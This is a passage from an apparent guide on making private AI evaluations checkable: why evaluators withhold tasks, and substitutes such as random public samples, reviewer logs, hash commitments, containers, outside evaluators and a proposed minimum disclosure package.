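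Journal policies alone may not make code much more available. According to *Low availability of code in ecology*, the number of ecology journals that required or encouraged code sharing rose from 14 of 96 in 2015 to 72 in 2020, but only 27% of 346 sampled articles provided code. Some of these policies only encourage sharing, so we can't tell from these figures what a strictly enforced rule would achieve.

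### Why evaluators keep things private

Modellers who withhold code often just haven't prepared it for others. AI evaluators have stronger reasons.

Published tasks may end up in training data, so ARC Prize bases its official ARC-AGI-3 scores on unpublished games. Publishing tasks can also be dangerous. For example, questions about biological weapons, together with their correct answers, could help someone build such a weapon. OpenAI has dealt with this by publishing an example question with the dangerous parts removed.

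Commercial interest is harder to document, since companies rarely give it as their reason for keeping material private. OpenAI does not show GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning even to ARC Prize, probably in part because competitors could use it to train their own models.

Evaluators who use a model hosted by another company may be unable to publish everything, even if they want to. *Scientific Liquidity Agents* (2026), a simulation of scientific communities, used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google hosts. Its archive contains run records and scripts that recalculate the published numbers without the model, but not the complete requests to the model or the random draws. If Google withdraws the model, outsiders can still check the arithmetic, but they can't repeat the runs or send the same requests to another model.

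### Five substitutes for full publication

| Substitute | What a reader can check | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A public sample of tasks | Whether these tasks are clear and correctly graded, and how other systems do on them | That the private tasks are similar |
| Full logs for reviewers | The reviewers' findings on grading errors, broken tools and cheating | The reviewers, and that the logs are complete |
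| A fingerprint of the task set, published in advance | Whether files released later are the ones fixed before the run | That the evaluators used those files, and that the tasks are sound |
| A container that others can run | How the harness works, and what it does with other models | That the original run used the same container |
| An outside evaluator with access | Who tested the system, with what access, and who paid | The evaluator's skill and independence, and that the company supplied the model it sells |

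A public sample is informative only if the evaluator picks its tasks at random. Suppose an evaluator has 500 tasks and releases 50 at random. If 28 of the 500 were faulty, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be less than 5%. A reader who checks all 50 and finds no fault can therefore be fairly confident that less than 6% of the whole set is faulty. If the evaluator chose the 50 tasks by hand, the reader can't draw that conclusion. Released tasks may end up in training data, so the evaluator has to replace them before testing later models.

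**Logs** let reviewers find mistakes that don't show in the score, such as correct answers rejected because of a line break. But a company could delete the logs of embarrassing attempts before handing over the rest. To guard against this, the runner can send reviewers a fingerprint of each log as soon as the attempt ends, so that they can tell if a log is later missing or edited.

An evaluator who keeps the tasks secret can still publish a **cryptographic fingerprint**, or hash, of the task file before the first run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The common method SHA-256 gives 64 characters for a file of any length. Changing a single letter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same one. Anyone who later receives the file can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one to check that the file hasn't changed.

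Short files need extra protection because outsiders can guess their contents. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has only 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible versions, and a computer can calculate all their fingerprints within seconds. The evaluator can prevent such guessing by adding a long random string to the file and revealing the string only when releasing the file.

Dishonest evaluators could also publish fingerprints for ten task sets and later reveal only the one with the best result, so readers need to see every fingerprint the evaluator has published. They also need to know when each fingerprint was made. *Scientific Liquidity Agents* lists SHA-256 fingerprints of its files, but the records were frozen on 15 January 2026, three days after the date on the main reports. Readers can use the fingerprints to check that nobody has altered the files since then, but not that the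 design came before the results.

Fingerprints can also make a public sample of tasks fair. The evaluator publishes a numbered list with one fingerprint per task, and a later public lottery draw determines which tasks to reveal. The evaluator can't influence the draw, and it can't replace a bad task afterwards because the new task wouldn't match the published fingerprint.

A **container** preserves the software around an evaluation, which otherwise becomes harder to run over time. Heather and colleagues could no longer use one study's web application because the site that hosted it had shut down. An evaluator with secret tasks can release a container with the runner, scaffold, grader and a few public tasks. This can be enough to expose a serious problem, as happened when OpenAI examined ARC Prize's harness on the public games. However, a container can't include a hosted model.

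An outside evaluator can test the claim itself, but evaluators rarely get to see everything. ARC Prize, for example, had no access to Astra's hidden reasoning. Readers also need to know whether the company could block publication of a bad result. STREAM accepts a public statement from an independent body in place of sensitive details. Such a statement is more useful if it lists what the body checked and what it was not allowed to see.

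### A minimum package for a fully private evaluation

If the tasks, code, logs and model all have to stay private, evaluators can still publish the items listed below. The list is a proposal, not an established standard, and combines the substitutes above with the documentation from earlier sections.

1. **Before the first run:** the claim, the results that would count against it, and fingerprints of the tasks, prompts, grading code, settings and analysis plan. They belong in a dated public archive.
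2. **A description of the setup** in the seven ODD elements and the four extra fields for AI models, without the text of the tasks. It includes the number of tasks, how the evaluators wrote and checked them, and every limit on time, tokens and attempts.
3. **Two or three example tasks**, retired or written for the purpose, each with a complete log and its grade.
4. **Item-level results** under neutral task numbers, with the outcome of every attempt, the tokens used, and whether it ended in a submission, an error or a time-out. This reveals almost nothing about the tasks but lets readers recalculate the score and its margin of error.
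5. **A signed statement from a named outsider** who has compared the files with the fingerprints, repeated part of the run, and regraded at least 60 attempts chosen at random. If all 60 grades are correct, an error rate above 5% is unlikely. The outsider also discloses any payment and any restrictions on access or publication.
6. **A list of what is missing**, with the reason for each item and a date or condition for its release, such as the retirement of the task set.

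Only the outsider's work tests whether the score is true, because a company could invent the item-level results and the fingerprints would still match.
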